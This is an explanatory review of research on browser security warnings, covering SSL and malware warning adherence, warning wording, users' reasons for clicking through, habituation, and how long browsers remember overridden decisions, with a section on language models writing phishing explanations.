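Six of the 20 novices interviewed thought that a bank's website ought to be safe because banks have good security. Two novices wanted to change the computer's settings to stop the bank's warning from appearing. The advanced users also believed that banks have good security, but they strongly advised against proceeding. If a bank looks after its certificates, a warning on its site is less likely to be the bank's own mistake.

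Felt and colleagues reason the same way as the advanced users. The logic is sound, but the difference between banks and other sites may be small, because Acer and colleagues traced about half of Chrome's certificate errors to users' devices and networks. Suppose again that attackers intercept 10 in every million connections and that 1% of the others set off a false alarm. If a bank never made a mistake of its own, its false-alarm rate would fall to about 0.5%, and the chance that a warning there came from an attack would rise only from 0.1% to 0.2%. A user can learn more by checking whether other secure sites load normally, since a wrong clock or a network filter usually affects those too.

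### Google's survey questions

Felt and colleagues tested the wording of warnings through Google Consumer Surveys, which makes visitors to news sites and other pages answer a question before they can read on. They chose it because it interrupts people on their way to a website, as a warning does. Each respondent saw a question beside a picture of one warning. The warning used the text from Chrome 36, Internet Explorer 11, Firefox 31 or Safari 7, or Google's proposed new text, always in the same neutral layout. The questions covered three topics, two of which had two versions, so there were five questions and 25 combinations of question and text. Each combination got at least 300 responses, and the total was 7,537.

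The question about the source of the threat was "What might happen if you ignored this error while checking your email?" People could answer "Your computer might get malware" or "A hacker might read your email", and Felt and colleagues counted the second as correct. The table also gives each text's reading grade, an estimate of the level of US schooling a reader needs.

| Warning text | Reading grade | Correct on threat source |
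|---|---|---|
| Google's new text | 6.6 | 49.2% |
| Chrome 36 | 11.0 | 37.7% |
| Internet Explorer 11 | 10.5 | 39.3% |
| Firefox 31 | 8.7 | 39.3% |
| Safari 7 | 8.0 | 35.9% |

The new text scored 11.5 points higher than Chrome's old text. Allowing for chance, the true difference was probably between 4 and 19 points. But guessing would have produced the right answer 50% of the time, so the best text only matched chance and the other four did worse.

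Felt and colleagues took this as a sign that the older texts were counterproductive. They may be right, but they had no group that answered without seeing a warning text, so they can't rule out that respondents already expected malware before reading one, as the novices in the interviews did.

The question also doesn't quite measure what it was meant to. A hacker could read someone's email by breaking into the email company's computers, so a person could choose the correct answer without realising that the threat is on the network. The new text lists "messages" among the things an attacker might steal, which strongly hints at the correct answer. The malware answer also isn't entirely wrong, because an attacker who controls the connection can add malware to a page.

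Felt and colleagues asked what data a hacker might be able to see if the respondent ignored the error on facebook.com or bankofamerica.com. The choices were photos posted by friends, movies the respondent had watched, bank statements, documents on the computer, and "All of the above". The intended answers were photos for Facebook and statements for the bank. With the new text, 12% chose the intended answer for Facebook and 75% chose "All of the above". For the bank, the figures were 18% and 65%. The differences between the five texts were not statistically significant.

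Most people therefore overestimated the danger. Those who chose "All of the above" included the right data but did not know that the danger was limited to one site. Counting them, 87% recognised the risk to the photos and 83% recognised the risk to the bank statements.

That mistake may make people more careful, but if they think every warning means everything is at risk, they can't weigh a warning at a bank differently from one at a film site. They may also believe that their antivirus program will protect them, a myth that Felt and colleagues found in earlier studies.

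The questions about false alarms went only to people who had checked a bank balance online. One group rated, on a five-point scale, how likely it was that a hacker could see their balance if they ignored the error while paying bills. The other group rated how likely it was that a hacker could see which movies they had watched. With all five warning texts, people thought a hacker was more likely to see the bank balance than the movies.

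Felt and colleagues were encouraged by this, because it suggested that people could judge false alarms to some extent.

However, the ratings are a weak test of this if respondents were only thinking about what hackers want. Someone who had never heard of a false alarm could give the same answer, because a thief gains more from a bank account than from a list of films. An average would also hide any minority who believe, as the six novices did, that a bank's warning is safe to ignore.

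### Short, plain and specific

Felt and colleagues tried to follow the published advice on warnings, but parts of it conflict. Designers should be brief, because people who see a lot of text often read none of it. They should use plain words, since people are more likely to follow "open a window" than "use in a well-ventilated room". They should also describe the specific risk, which takes more words and sometimes technical ones. Google put brevity and plain language first:

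| | Chrome 36 | New text |
|---|---|---|
| Title | "The site's security certificate is not trusted!" | "Your connection is not private" |
| Technical cause | The computer's operating system does not trust the certificate's issuer | Only under "Advanced" |
| Harmless explanation | The server may have made its own certificate | None |
| Possible attack | Someone may be intercepting communications | Attackers may be stealing information |
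| Data at risk | "your communications" | Passwords, messages or credit cards, as examples |
| Advice | Do not proceed, especially if the warning is new for this site | None |

The new text is much easier to read, but it lacks the harmless explanation and the hint that a warning is more worrying on a site that has never shown one before. Both could help someone recognise a false alarm. The new text also refers to attackers stealing information "from example.com", which a reader could take to mean that the attackers have broken into the site.

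Simpler language alone doesn't explain the survey results. Of the four older texts, Safari's had the lowest reading grade and the lowest score on the source of the threat, although the differences among the four scores are small enough to be due to chance. Felt and colleagues suggest that a longer or more technical text, or a picture of an eavesdropper between the user's computer and the server, might work better.

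They also cite a more successful attempt by Biddle and colleagues, who rewrote the boxes that showed certificate information in Internet Explorer 7. One participant had said of the original, "I don't know what 'encrypted' means". The new version removed the technical language and explained secrecy and authentication separately, and people understood it better. But these boxes were not warnings, so people may have read them more patiently.

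### Better understanding without better adherence

In Google's field experiment, the new words raised adherence by only 1.2 percentage points when Chrome showed them in the old design. It is tempting to conclude that understanding a warning makes no difference to what people do, but the experiment was too small to show that. Suppose that the whole 11.5-point gain in the survey was real understanding, and that a person who understands the threat is 20 points more likely to turn back. The expected rise in adherence is then:

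0.115 × 20 points = 2.3 points

Chance could move the experiment's result by about two points either way, so a benefit of this size could easily have gone unnoticed. Chrome users also probably gained less understanding than survey respondents did, because the respondents were asked about the warning, while Chrome users made half of their decisions within 2.1 seconds.

Understanding a warning can also make people less likely to heed it. *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?* (2022), a study of people who work in IT, summarises a finding from Sunshine's survey: respondents who understood the warnings were more likely to heed those about a wrong name, but saw little risk in an expired certificate. This distinction is reasonable, because many certificates expire when their owners forget to renew them. If better wording led more people to stop at wrong names and more to proceed past expired certificates,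 the overall adherence rate might not change.

A good test would measure how often people heed warnings about real attacks separately from how often they heed false alarms. Researchers can do this in an experiment where they decide which warnings are false.

### Naming the consequences

In *Contextualized Web warnings, and how they cause distrust*, Bartsch, Volkamer and colleagues tried making warnings more specific. They first asked seven security experts and seven other people to sort websites by what would happen if someone got into their accounts. When discussing risks, the experts mentioned consequences more often than the others did and described them more concretely. The researchers then wrote warnings that described concrete consequences. On a bank's site, for example, the warning stated that there was probably an attack and that attackers could plunder the user's account.

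Researchers tested the warnings on 36 people without a security background, who did web tasks in a laboratory. Half saw the specific warnings and half saw text adapted from existing ones. Adherence was 46% with the specific warnings and 17% with the adapted text. In interviews afterwards, people who had seen the specific warnings talked more about losing money and less about technicalities such as missing encryption.

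Understanding seems to have changed behaviour here, but the specific warnings also had boxes highlighting particular dangers, and Bartsch and colleagues think the number of boxes probably influenced people more than the words did. With these warnings, people turned back from an online shop and a social network more often than the risk justified. Adherence to the standard text followed the actual risk more closely.

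Specific warnings also gave people more to disagree with. Some doubted that the attack could happen or that the consequences would follow, and others distrusted the basis for the warning, such as ratings by other users. One participant didn't believe that an employer could obtain the data, because employers aren't allowed to. Five people complained that there was too much text or that it was too small. Bartsch and colleagues also cite an experiment by Krol and colleagues in which mentioning specific consequences made no significant difference to behaviour.

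### Explanations written by language models

A phishing warning can point to visible evidence, such as a misleading address, which gives designers more to explain than a certificate error does. Desolda, Aneke and colleagues showed such explanations to 150 people in a remote survey (*Explanations in warning dialogs to help users defend against phishing attacks*). Participants understood most of them, but the researchers thought users' interest and trust needed more attention.

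Explanations may also change behaviour. In an experiment by Greco and colleagues, explanations written by people reduced the click-through rate for phishing links in emails from 20.8% to 11.8%. But experts can't write a new explanation for every phishing attack, so researchers have begun using language models to write them.

*Can Large Language Models Automate Phishing Warning Explanations?* (Cau, Desolda and colleagues, 2025) compared explanations written by experts with ones written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B. The 750 participants believed they were testing an email program. Their inbox held 14 messages, two of them phishing, and clicking a phishing link brought up a warning. One genuine email also triggered a warning, so the researchers could see how people responded to a false alarm.

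When explanations pointed out suspicious features, people clicked through about 14% of the phishing warnings with Llama's text and 7% to 9% with Claude's. (The paper gives slightly different rates in different places.) The difference was not statistically significant. Participants found Llama's explanations clearer but were no safer with them, so asking people whether an explanation is clear is a poor substitute for measuring what they do.

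The evidence doesn't support Cau and colleagues' conclusion that Claude can replace human experts without reducing protection. They found no significant difference between the two, but each group saw at most 300 phishing warnings, too few to rule out a difference of several points, and the results for the experts' text came from an earlier experiment.

When warnings included Llama's explanations of suspicious features, people clicked through 14.4% of the false warnings about the genuine email, almost exactly the same rate as for phishing. The explanations evidently didn't help them tell the two apart. This isn't surprising, because the researchers had asked Llama to explain why the genuine email was suspicious. They rejected two other models partly because they couldn't get either one to write such an explanation, although the lack of a good reason might have been a useful clue that the warning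 was wrong.

Saha Roy, Torres and Nilizadeh (2025), in *Explain, Don't Just Warn!*, tested whether what people learn from warnings helps them when there is no warning. Their program, PhishXplain, creates warnings using a small language model that runs on the user's computer. The model picks the site's suspicious features from a fixed list of 26 and fills in the details, and the program marks them on a picture of the page. Half of the 150 participants saw four of these warnings, and the other half saw Google's generic warning for the same four sites. Everyone then judged eight new sites without any warnings.

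| Sites judged correctly | After explanations | After generic warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Four phishing sites | 87% | 60% |
| Four genuine sites | 74% | 65% |

People who had seen the explanations recognised far more of the phishing sites without becoming more suspicious of genuine ones. This is better evidence of understanding than a correct answer to a multiple-choice question about a warning, because they had to apply what they had learned. But Saha Roy and colleagues chose phishing sites with features like those in the explanations, and they tested people in the same session, so the experiment did not measure how long the learning lasted. Before the test, they had also asked participants to say why each site was phishing, with the warning available to reread. Few people study a real warning that closely.

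Language models also make mistakes. Cau and colleagues checked every explanation by hand before using it and rejected some, including one that claimed addresses ending in ".com" typically belong to companies of a different type from Amazon. PhishXplain's fixed list reduces such errors, and when Saha Roy and colleagues checked its warnings for 500 phishing sites, 96% of the 1,368 reasons it gave were correct. The other 52 could have affected up to one warning in ten. *Actionable Cybersecurity Notifications for Smart Homes* (2025), a study of security messages written by GPT-4o, lists the effect of such errors on users' trust and safety as an open question.

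## Why people proceed: trust in the site, past visits and stated reasons

Many people click through a warning because they trust the site behind it. *Your Reputation Precedes You* (Almuhimedi, Felt and colleagues, 2014) studied this with Chrome's malware warning. These warnings are rarely false alarms, so Google wanted nobody to click through them. It still let users proceed, because a determined user might otherwise turn off Safe Browsing or open the site in a browser that gave no warning.

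### Past visits

Google changed Chrome 32 to check, whenever it showed a malware warning, whether the site was already in the user's browsing history. Chrome recorded the result and the user's decision, but not the site's address. From 28 January to 24 February 2014, users who shared statistics saw 3,875,758 malware warnings. They clicked through 25.4% of warnings for sites they had visited before and 13.1% of warnings for new sites.

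The data are observational, so trust may not explain the whole difference. People return to sites they want to use, which gives them more reason to proceed. Clicking through a warning also adds the site to the user's history, so if a second warning appeared, the site would count as familiar. The familiar group may therefore contain more people who tend to proceed anyway. But Chrome counted a familiar site as new if the user had cleared their history or normally visited it on another device, which would make the measured difference too small.

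The daily click-through rate ranged from 9.3% to 17.2% for new sites and from 15.6% to 54.3% for familiar sites. Almuhimedi and colleagues expected the overall rate to be higher on days when more warnings were about familiar sites. They found no significant relationship and concluded that the mix of sites did not cause the daily changes in the overall rate.

The mix of familiar and new sites can't be the main cause, but the test was too weak to rule it out as a contributor. Based on the two average rates, a day with only familiar sites should have a rate 12.3 points higher than a day with only new ones. The team estimated the difference at 7.5 points, give or take about 14 points, which is consistent with both 12.3 points and no effect.

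News reports may also have led users to proceed. On 4 February 2013, Google added an advertising network to its malware list because the network's home page had been compromised. Chrome then showed malware warnings on sites that used the network, including the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. The number of warnings rose from about 100,000 on a typical day to 1,254,520. The network called the warnings a false alarm, news outlets repeated this, and users clicked through 15% of the warnings.

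Five days later, a compromised advertising network set off warnings on YouTube and ABC News. This time, news stories and social media posts urged people to heed the warning, and the click-through rate fell from 15% to 8%. Almuhimedi and colleagues call this evidence anecdotal, but if the news reports caused the drop, people can be persuaded to stay away even from a site they know well.

### A famous site and an unknown blog

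Almuhimedi and colleagues surveyed US Chrome users to find out why people trusted some sites more than the warning. They ran the survey on Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay, and got 1,386 usable responses. Participants looked at screenshots, imagined following a link that led to a malware warning, and said what they would do and why.

In one experiment, each person considered two links from a friend's Facebook status, one to YouTube and one to an obscure blog. The researchers varied the wording between groups. The table shows how many people said they would proceed. Each figure is based on 151 to 171 answers.

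| Version of the survey | YouTube | Unknown blog |
|---|---|---|
| Imagining it happened to them | 37% | 3% |
| Advising a friend | 38% | 3% |
| Playing someone else | 36% | 8% |
| Reading about malware first | 31% | 4% |
| Able to open further pages before deciding | 15% | 2% |

People were far more willing to proceed to YouTube than to the blog in every version. Across all versions, 77% thought an infection was the most likely result of proceeding to the blog, compared with 34% for YouTube. One participant wrote, "I frequent youtube.com a lot and I have never gotten any malware".

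The source of the link mattered much less. In a second experiment, the link always led to YouTube but came from either a friend's Facebook status or a song lyrics site, a type of site with a reputation for malware. Between 31% and 33% of participants said they would proceed from Facebook and between 24% and 28% from the lyrics site, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some participants distrusted links on Facebook, so the contrast may have been weaker than the researchers intended. In the interviews for *Exploring Website Location as a Security Indicator* (2016), people relied on friends' experiences to judge whether to trust a site, so a friend's opinion of a site may carry more weight than a link the friend has posted.

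Some people confused malware warnings with SSL warnings. One participant trusted YouTube despite a malware warning because "sometimes the internet browser doesn't have the right certificate". That could reasonably explain an SSL warning, but malware warnings are rarely wrong. Almuhimedi and colleagues worried that false alarms about certificates were making people take malware warnings less seriously. Google gave the SSL warning a yellow-orange background to help people tell the two apart.

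Others wanted more evidence. When the survey let people open further pages, 16% did so for YouTube and 3% for the blog. Those who opened them proceeded at the same rate as everyone else, but the 16% were only about 26 people, too few to show that information makes no difference. Several people complained that Google's security guide was too general, so Google linked instead to a report on why Chrome blocks sites.

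### How a trusted site becomes dangerous

Attackers can infect an honest site through a flaw in its software, an advertisement, something a visitor posts or a feature supplied by another company. In late October 2013, Google's list of unsafe sites briefly included php.net, the PHP programming language's website and then the 228th most visited site in the world. Chrome's daily click-through rate for malware warnings peaked at 27% that week.

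A regular visitor may conclude that a warning is a mistake because the site has always been safe. Years of safe visits are good evidence that infections there are rare, but they don't show that the warning is wrong, because that also depends on how often Google lists such sites by mistake. Suppose that a well-run site is infected on 1 visit in 10,000, that Google detects every infection, and that it lists the site by mistake on 1 visit in 100,000. Most visitors would never encounter an infection there, yet 10 of every 11 warnings would be correct.

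Chrome's warning already stated that the site could be dangerous "even if you have visited this website safely in the past". Almuhimedi and colleagues could not tell whether participants had missed this sentence or didn't believe it. For well-known sites, they recommended a separate warning explaining that the site is usually safe but has been temporarily compromised. People could then believe the warning without changing their opinion of the site.

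Familiarity misleads people differently with phishing than with SSL warnings. A phishing page copies the look of a site the victim trusts, such as her bank's, but she has probably never visited the phishing page's address. With an SSL warning, she may be right to trust the bank and still be in danger, because the attacker is on the network.

### Reasons given at real warnings

Almuhimedi's participants responded to screenshots. For *An Experience Sampling Study of User Reactions to Browser Warnings in the Field*, Reeder, Felt and colleagues (2018) instead surveyed more than 6,000 Chrome and Firefox users who had just encountered real warnings. Experience sampling means asking people about an event when it happens, so they don't have to recall it weeks later.

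People gave many reasons for heeding or ignoring the warnings, and the reasons varied with the situation. According to *Will You Trust This TLS Certificate?*, the most common reason for ignoring an SSL warning was that the person knew and trusted the site, for example because it was their own site or their company's internal one.

Some of these are good reasons. A person who made the certificate for her own server knows why the browser rejects it. An employee whose company's internal site has shown the same warning for years also has some grounds to proceed, although an attacker on the office network could exploit that. Someone who just trusts an online shop has no such explanation for the warning. In the 2016 interviews, some people knowingly took a risk by ignoring certificate warnings for convenience or to get access to a service.

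Reeder and colleagues found no single dominant failure, such as habituation, that kept people from making good decisions. They concluded that further improvement would require correcting many smaller, situation-specific misunderstandings. Chrome's page for errors caused by a wrong clock is one such fix.

Their conclusion about habituation is harder to support with a survey. People who dismiss warnings automatically may have no reason in mind when they click, and "I trust this site" is an easy one to give when surveyed. They may also dismiss the survey, which would leave them out of the results.

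### What a stated reason can establish

Many people click through a warning within a second or two, so they may have thought of the reasons they give afterwards only when asked.

What else is in the survey also seems to affect people's answers. Both of Almuhimedi's experiments included the same link from a friend's Facebook status to YouTube. 34% of people thought that proceeding to YouTube would most likely cause an infection when the other link led to the unknown blog, compared with 51% when the other link came from the lyrics site.

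The survey figures are also unreliable predictions of behaviour. When people could choose to open further pages, the share who said they would proceed to YouTube fell from 37% to 15%, probably because proceeding took an extra step. Respondents were about ten times as likely to say they would proceed to YouTube as to the blog, whereas real Chrome users were only twice as likely to proceed to a familiar site as to a new one. Part of that gap exists because YouTube and an obscure blog are extreme examples of familiar and unfamiliar sites.

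Watching people can reveal reasons they might not mention in a survey. In *I'm trying not to get hacked* (2026), researchers observed a small group of adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities as they responded to security notifications. Five chose "Back to safety" on an SSL warning. One took the warning icon to mean "do not look at it". Another clicked immediately while distracted by a conversation. A third started to read the text, left the page, then looked at the researcher and smiled, so the researcher's presence may have influenced the choice.

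Stated reasons are most useful for finding out what people believe, including mistaken beliefs, such as that a Mac or an antivirus program makes it safe to proceed. To show that a mistaken belief causes click-throughs, researchers need an experiment that corrects the belief for some users and compares their behaviour with that of users who weren't corrected. Google did roughly this when it tested its plainer SSL warning text, which barely changed adherence.

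### When it is rational to ignore a warning

People may also be right to ignore security advice, even if they give poor reasons for doing so. Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, argues that much of this advice costs users more in effort than it saves them in harm. On his account, following advice is worthwhile only if:

cost of following it < reduction in the chance of harm × size of the harm

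Suppose an attack affects 1% of users a year and each victim spends 10 hours clearing up. The average loss per user is 0.01 × 10 hours, or 6 minutes a year. Advice that prevented every attack would therefore be worth following only if it took less than one second a day.

Herley applies this to the advice that people should inspect web addresses to avoid phishing. He put American phishing losses at $60 million a year, or 33 cents for each of 180 million adults online. At the minimum wage of $7.25 an hour, a person earns 33 cents in less than three minutes. If everyone spent a minute a day reading addresses, their time, valued at twice the minimum wage, would cost $15.9 billion a year, about 265 times the losses.

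The calculation leaves out the time victims spend recovering, but including it makes little difference. Herley cites an estimate that 0.37% of users fall for phishing each year. If each victim spent 10 hours recovering, that would add about two minutes a year to the average user's losses.

However, Herley's argument about reading addresses doesn't apply directly to phishing warnings. People would have to read addresses every day, whereas a browser warning takes no effort until it appears. At that point, the user has to compare the risk of proceeding with the cost of giving up the page. Let q be the chance that the warning is correct, H the average harm from proceeding if it is, and C the cost of giving up a harmless page. Turning back is worthwhile if:

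q × H > (1 − q) × C

For an SSL warning, take the earlier invented example in which 0.1% of warnings come from attacks, and suppose that an attack costs the user 10 hours. Turning back is then worthwhile only if losing a harmless page would cost her less than about 36 seconds:

(0.001 × 10 hours) ÷ 0.999 ≈ 0.01 hours ≈ 36 seconds

For a phishing warning, suppose that 99% are correct and that only one in ten people who proceed gives away a password. The average harm from proceeding to a phishing site is then one hour:

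(0.99 × 1 hour) ÷ 0.01 = 99 hours

Almost no web page is worth 99 hours, so Herley's argument is a poor defence of clicking through phishing warnings, though it can justify clicking through many SSL warnings. Even with SSL warnings, whether clicking through is justified depends on what the user could lose. For an activist whose messages an attack could expose to a government, the harm might be a hundred times as great, and turning back would then be worthwhile unless losing the page would set her back more than an hour.

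Herley went further and claimed that practically all certificate errors were false alarms. He knew of no evidence that a certificate error had ever saved a user from harm. Phishing sites rarely used certificates in 2009, and the few that did had valid ones, so neither caused errors. But Felt and colleagues cite real attacks that did set off SSL warnings. People who turn back at a warning may never find out that they avoided a real attack, so evidence of such cases would be scarce even if they were common.

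SSL warnings can also protect people who never see them. Herley himself says that attackers would rather go without a certificate than risk triggering a warning, and he accepts that browsers need certificates. If everybody clicked through, attackers would have less reason to avoid warnings, so each person who turns back helps to protect others. A user who considers only what she herself gains or loses overlooks this benefit.

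He also claims that users understand the risks better than the experts who advise them. Users may well be right that most SSL warnings are harmless, but the survey answers about malware are evidence against this broader claim. Someone who proceeds because she owns a Mac has misjudged the danger, and the few seconds she saves don't make proceeding a good decision.

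## Repeated warnings: habituation and remembered decisions

Someone whose office printer uses a self-signed certificate may get the same SSL warning every time she opens its settings page. She is right to proceed, but the repetition may make her less likely to notice a warning that matters. Researchers have tested two possible remedies. The browser can keep changing the warning's appearance so that she keeps looking at it, or it can remember her decision and stop showing the warning.

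### How attention fades and recovers

Habituation is the weakening of a response to a repeated stimulus. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues (2018), in *Tuning Out Security Warnings*, explain it with a theory from neuroscience in which the brain forms a model of something the first time a person sees it, then compares later sightings with that model. When they match, the person relies on the model and looks less closely, but attention returns if something has changed. Attention also recovers after a break, because the model fades.

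Vance and colleagues distinguish habituation from habit. A habit is a learned action that gets a person something, such as clicking "Proceed" to reach a page. Habituation happens earlier and without the person's awareness. She takes in less of the warning, regardless of how she then responds to it.

Researchers can measure habituation with a brain scanner, which detects weaker activity in the visual areas when an image is familiar, or with an eye tracker, which counts how many times a person's gaze stops on the image. *A Week to Remember* (Weinberger and Felt, 2016) describes a scanning experiment by Anderson and colleagues in which people did less visual processing of a security dialog after seeing it once, and much less after 13 exposures. An eye-tracking experiment in *Your Memory is Working Against You* (Anderson, Jenkins and colleagues, 2016) found that people habituated less to warnings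 that repeatedly changed their appearance. Each experiment took place in a single session, so neither could measure recovery from one day to the next.

Vance and colleagues therefore scanned 15 people, aged 19 to 29, on five consecutive days while tracking their eyes. Each day, participants saw 20 security warnings four times each in the same form and another 20 in four different forms. The variations were a warning symbol, a red background, a jiggle and a zoom. The team mixed in pictures of ordinary software, some new each day, to separate habituation from tiredness. Participants had three seconds to rate how severe each message was.

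The average number of times a participant's gaze stopped on a warning fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.35 on the fifth. Within a day, it fell by about 0.25 with each repetition, or 0.76 from the first viewing to the fourth. It rose by about 0.37 overnight, which reversed roughly half of each day's loss, and the rest accumulated over the five days.

Changing the warning's appearance slowed the decline by about a third within a day and a fifth across days, but did not increase the overnight recovery. The brain scans also showed less habituation to the changing warnings. The participants were rating pictures in a scanner and had no decision to make, so the experiment could not show whether looking less leads people to take more risks.

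### Three weeks of warnings on people's own phones

Vance and colleagues tested this with students who downloaded apps to their own Android phones. The team built an app store but told the students that it had nothing to do with the researchers. Every weekday for three weeks, the students picked three apps out of ten to install and rank. Before each download, a warning listed the app's permissions. The students were told to reject any app that requested permission to charge their credit card, delete their photos, record sound at any time or sell their browsing data, and had to pass a quiz on this list before starting.

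Of the 134 students who began, 102 took part long enough to be included. They saw an average of 4.74 warnings a day, and about a third of the 7,248 warnings included a forbidden permission. The table shows how often students rejected the apps with forbidden permissions.

| Warning | Students | Start | After three weeks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the same design | 55 | 87% | 55% |
| Design changed each time | 47 | 87% | 76% |

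The 21-point difference at the end is good evidence that appearance matters, because the researchers assigned the designs at random. The study also ran much longer than Google's 2013 design experiment, which lasted ten days.

Students also showed some sign of recovery. After a break of a day or more, their odds of rejecting a forbidden app were about 2.2 times as high. That estimate is imprecise, and it was statistically significant only because the researchers used a one-sided test, which looks for a change in only one direction.

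Vance and colleagues acknowledge that adherence may also have declined because students learned that the warnings were empty threats, since nothing bad happened to those who installed a forbidden app. They reply that the group with changing designs faced no consequences either, yet its adherence stayed much higher. This is convincing about the difference between the groups, but adherence in the second group still fell by 11 points, and disbelief could explain that fall just as well as habituation.

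The students also saw about as many warnings in a day as a typical Chrome user sees SSL warnings in five months. Browser users may recover much more of their attention in the longer gaps between warnings. The experiment is a closer match for AI agents' permission prompts, which can come many times a day.

### Harmless notices that look like warnings

People may also habituate to a warning they have never seen if it resembles something they see all the time, an effect psychologists call generalisation. This could matter a great deal because software companies deliberately give their messages a consistent look, and Android users in one large analysis received an average of 26 notifications a day.

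Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2019), in *The Fog of Warnings*, tested this with 600 people recruited on Mechanical Turk. The participants sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs, with ten seconds for each picture and a small penalty for mistakes. After each picture, a box reported their score, and they had to click "continue". A Firefox security message replaced this box after the first picture for half the participants, and after the fifteenth for the other half, who had by then dismissed 14 score boxes.

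Two of the security messages, a request for the user's location and a request to install a browser extension, looked like the score box. Two others, about saving a program and opening a spreadsheet with macros (small programs inside a document), looked different. The click-through rates below are converted from the odds in the paper, and each is based on about 60 people.

| Security message | After first picture | After fifteenth picture |
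|---|---|---|
| Location request (similar to score box) | 25% | 46% |
| Extension request (similar) | 25% | 39% |
| Saving a program (different) | 3% | 3% |
| Opening a spreadsheet with macros (different) | 13% | 8% |

Vance and colleagues concluded that habituation to the score box had carried over to the messages that resembled it. The evidence for increased acceptance of the location request is reasonably solid, but the increase for the extension request is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. The comparison with the other two messages is weaker still, because so few people accepted them that a moderate increase could have gone undetected.

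To rule out tiredness, the researchers showed some participants a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. People took about as long to dismiss the duck after 15 pictures (4.0 seconds) as after one (4.2 seconds), whereas response times for the location request fell from about 4.2 seconds to 3.1. But response times for the message about saving a program also fell by half a second, which the researchers count as no change although their test gives p = 0.021. The researchers say they could not rule out that some of the extra speed came from learning the task, such as where to click.

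*The Fog of Warnings* (2025), a later journal article with the same main title, supports the main idea. It reports two field experiments and a brain-imaging experiment in which habituation carried over from ordinary notifications to security warnings. Changing how the warnings looked or how people had to respond to them reduced the effect. This fits Egelman's 2008 experiment, in which Firefox's unusual phishing warning worked far better than Internet Explorer's, which resembled the browser's certificate warnings.

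Even if people see too few SSL warnings to habituate to them directly, their habituation to cookie notices and update reminders could generalise to SSL warnings. But a full-page warning looks quite different from these notices and reminders, so the carry-over should be smaller than it was for the small boxes in the Batman experiment.

### Making people look at the important part

Changing a whole warning is a crude way to get attention if only one line of it matters, such as the name of the company behind a program. In *Your Attention Please*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2013) tested what they called attractors, changes to a dialog that draw the user's eye to the information she needs for the decision. Some were purely visual. Others temporarily blocked the dangerous option to direct her attention to that information first.

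Only 14% of Mechanical Turk users immediately noticed when the contents changed in a rapid series of repeated dialogs, according to Vance and colleagues' review of earlier research. In *Harder to Ignore?*, Bravo-Lillo, Cranor and colleagues (2014) then compared four frequencies of exposure and found that showing the dialog more often cut the proportion of users who immediately noticed a change to about a third.

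These experiments test attention more directly than a click-through rate does. The new contents called for a different decision, so users who responded as before had missed information they needed. But a rapid series of dialogs gives people almost no time to recover from habituation, so the 14% is not a good estimate of the share of browser users who would notice a change in a warning they see once a month.

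An attractor that blocks a button also makes users wait, and most of that waiting is for false alarms. Suppose that an SSL warning makes everyone wait 10 seconds and that 1 warning in 1,000 comes from an attack, as in the earlier invented example. Users then wait a total of 10,000 seconds, or about 2.8 hours, for each attack. If a victim loses 10 hours to an attack, the delay is worthwhile only if it causes at least 28% of the people under attack to turn back when they would otherwise have proceeded. Phishing warnings are rarely wrong, so a delay there could save more time than it takes even if it persuaded only one person in a hundred.

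An easier method is to rearrange the parts of the warning. Vance and colleagues cite an experiment by Brustoloni and Villamarín-Salomón in which people ignored a security warning less often in risky situations when its buttons appeared in a random order. The random order makes it harder to click automatically, but it also inconveniences the printer's owner, who has nothing to learn from reading the warning again.

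### How long to remember a decision

Weinberger and Felt asked how long a browser should wait before repeating a warning that the user has overridden. In February 2016, the eight browsers they examined had four different policies among them. Safari discarded the decision when a Mac user restarted the browser but kept it permanently on an iPhone. Chrome had originally kept decisions only until the user shut it down, mainly because this was easy to program.

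A long memory saves people from repeated false alarms. But if someone has mistaken a real attack for a false alarm, it also gives the attacker longer before the browser asks again. Weinberger and Felt used two measures to balance these concerns. The first was the adherence rate, since a low rate suggests that people are seeing warnings they consider false. The second was the regret rate, which covers repeat warnings, meaning those for an error that the same user had previously chosen to override:

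Regret rate = repeat warnings at which the user turns back ÷ all repeat warnings × 100%

The researchers randomly assigned Chrome users on computers and phones to one of six policies. They ran the experiment for three months before collecting results, so that even the longest-lasting decisions could expire. They then recorded 1,614,542 warnings over 28 days.

| How long Chrome remembered | Adherence | Regret |
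|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarted | 56.35% | 15.98% |
| One day | 62.96% | 15.67% |
| Three days | 66.82% | 17.35% |
| One week | 69.88% | 20.59% |
| One month | 74.38% | 25.56% |
| Three months | 75.28% | 25.86% |

Adherence differed by 19 points between the shortest and longest policies, close to the 25 points that Chrome gained from its 2014 redesign. Weinberger and Felt chose to accept up to a five-point increase in regret over the original policy. The one-week policy had the highest adherence within that limit, and it increased regret by 4.61 points. They acknowledge that another company might weigh adherence and regret differently.

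Google adopted the one-week policy in Chrome 45 in September 2015. Over the next 9.3 million warnings the team examined, adherence was 71.79% and regret 18.20%, both slightly better than in the experiment.

### The same choices with different memories

The gains from remembering decisions for longer may come only from how warnings are counted, as did part of the gap between Chrome and Firefox in 2013. Suppose the printer's owner opens the settings page at 9 a.m. and 2 p.m. every day for 28 days, always proceeds, and closes the browser after each visit. In that time she also gets four SSL warnings on other sites and turns back each time.

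| How long the browser remembers | Printer warnings | All warnings | Click-through rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the browser restarts | 56 | 60 | 93% |
| One day | 28 | 32 | 88% |
| Three days | 10 | 14 | 71% |
| One week | 4 | 8 | 50% |
| One month | 1 | 5 | 20% |

With a one-week memory, for instance, warnings appear on the mornings of days 1, 8, 15 and 22.

The whole improvement in the experiment could come from how adherence is counted. If remembering decisions for a week removed 44% of the click-throughs and changed nothing else, adherence would rise from 56% to 70%. Weinberger and Felt hoped that fewer false alarms would, over time, make people take the remaining warnings more seriously, but they didn't show that this happened. They did show that users got fewer interruptions that they would have dismissed anyway, which is still a worthwhile benefit.

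The regret rate has the same problem. The printer's owner, who never turns back, sees 55 repeat warnings with the shortest memory and three with a one-week memory. If one other person sees a single repeat warning under either policy and turns back, the regret rate for the two of them is 1 in 56 with the shortest memory and 1 in 4 with the one-week memory. So regret may be higher under longer policies partly because they remove routine click-throughs, and Weinberger and Felt's five-point limit may have been stricter than they intended. Turning back doesn't always mean regret either, since, as they point out, someone might just have got distracted.

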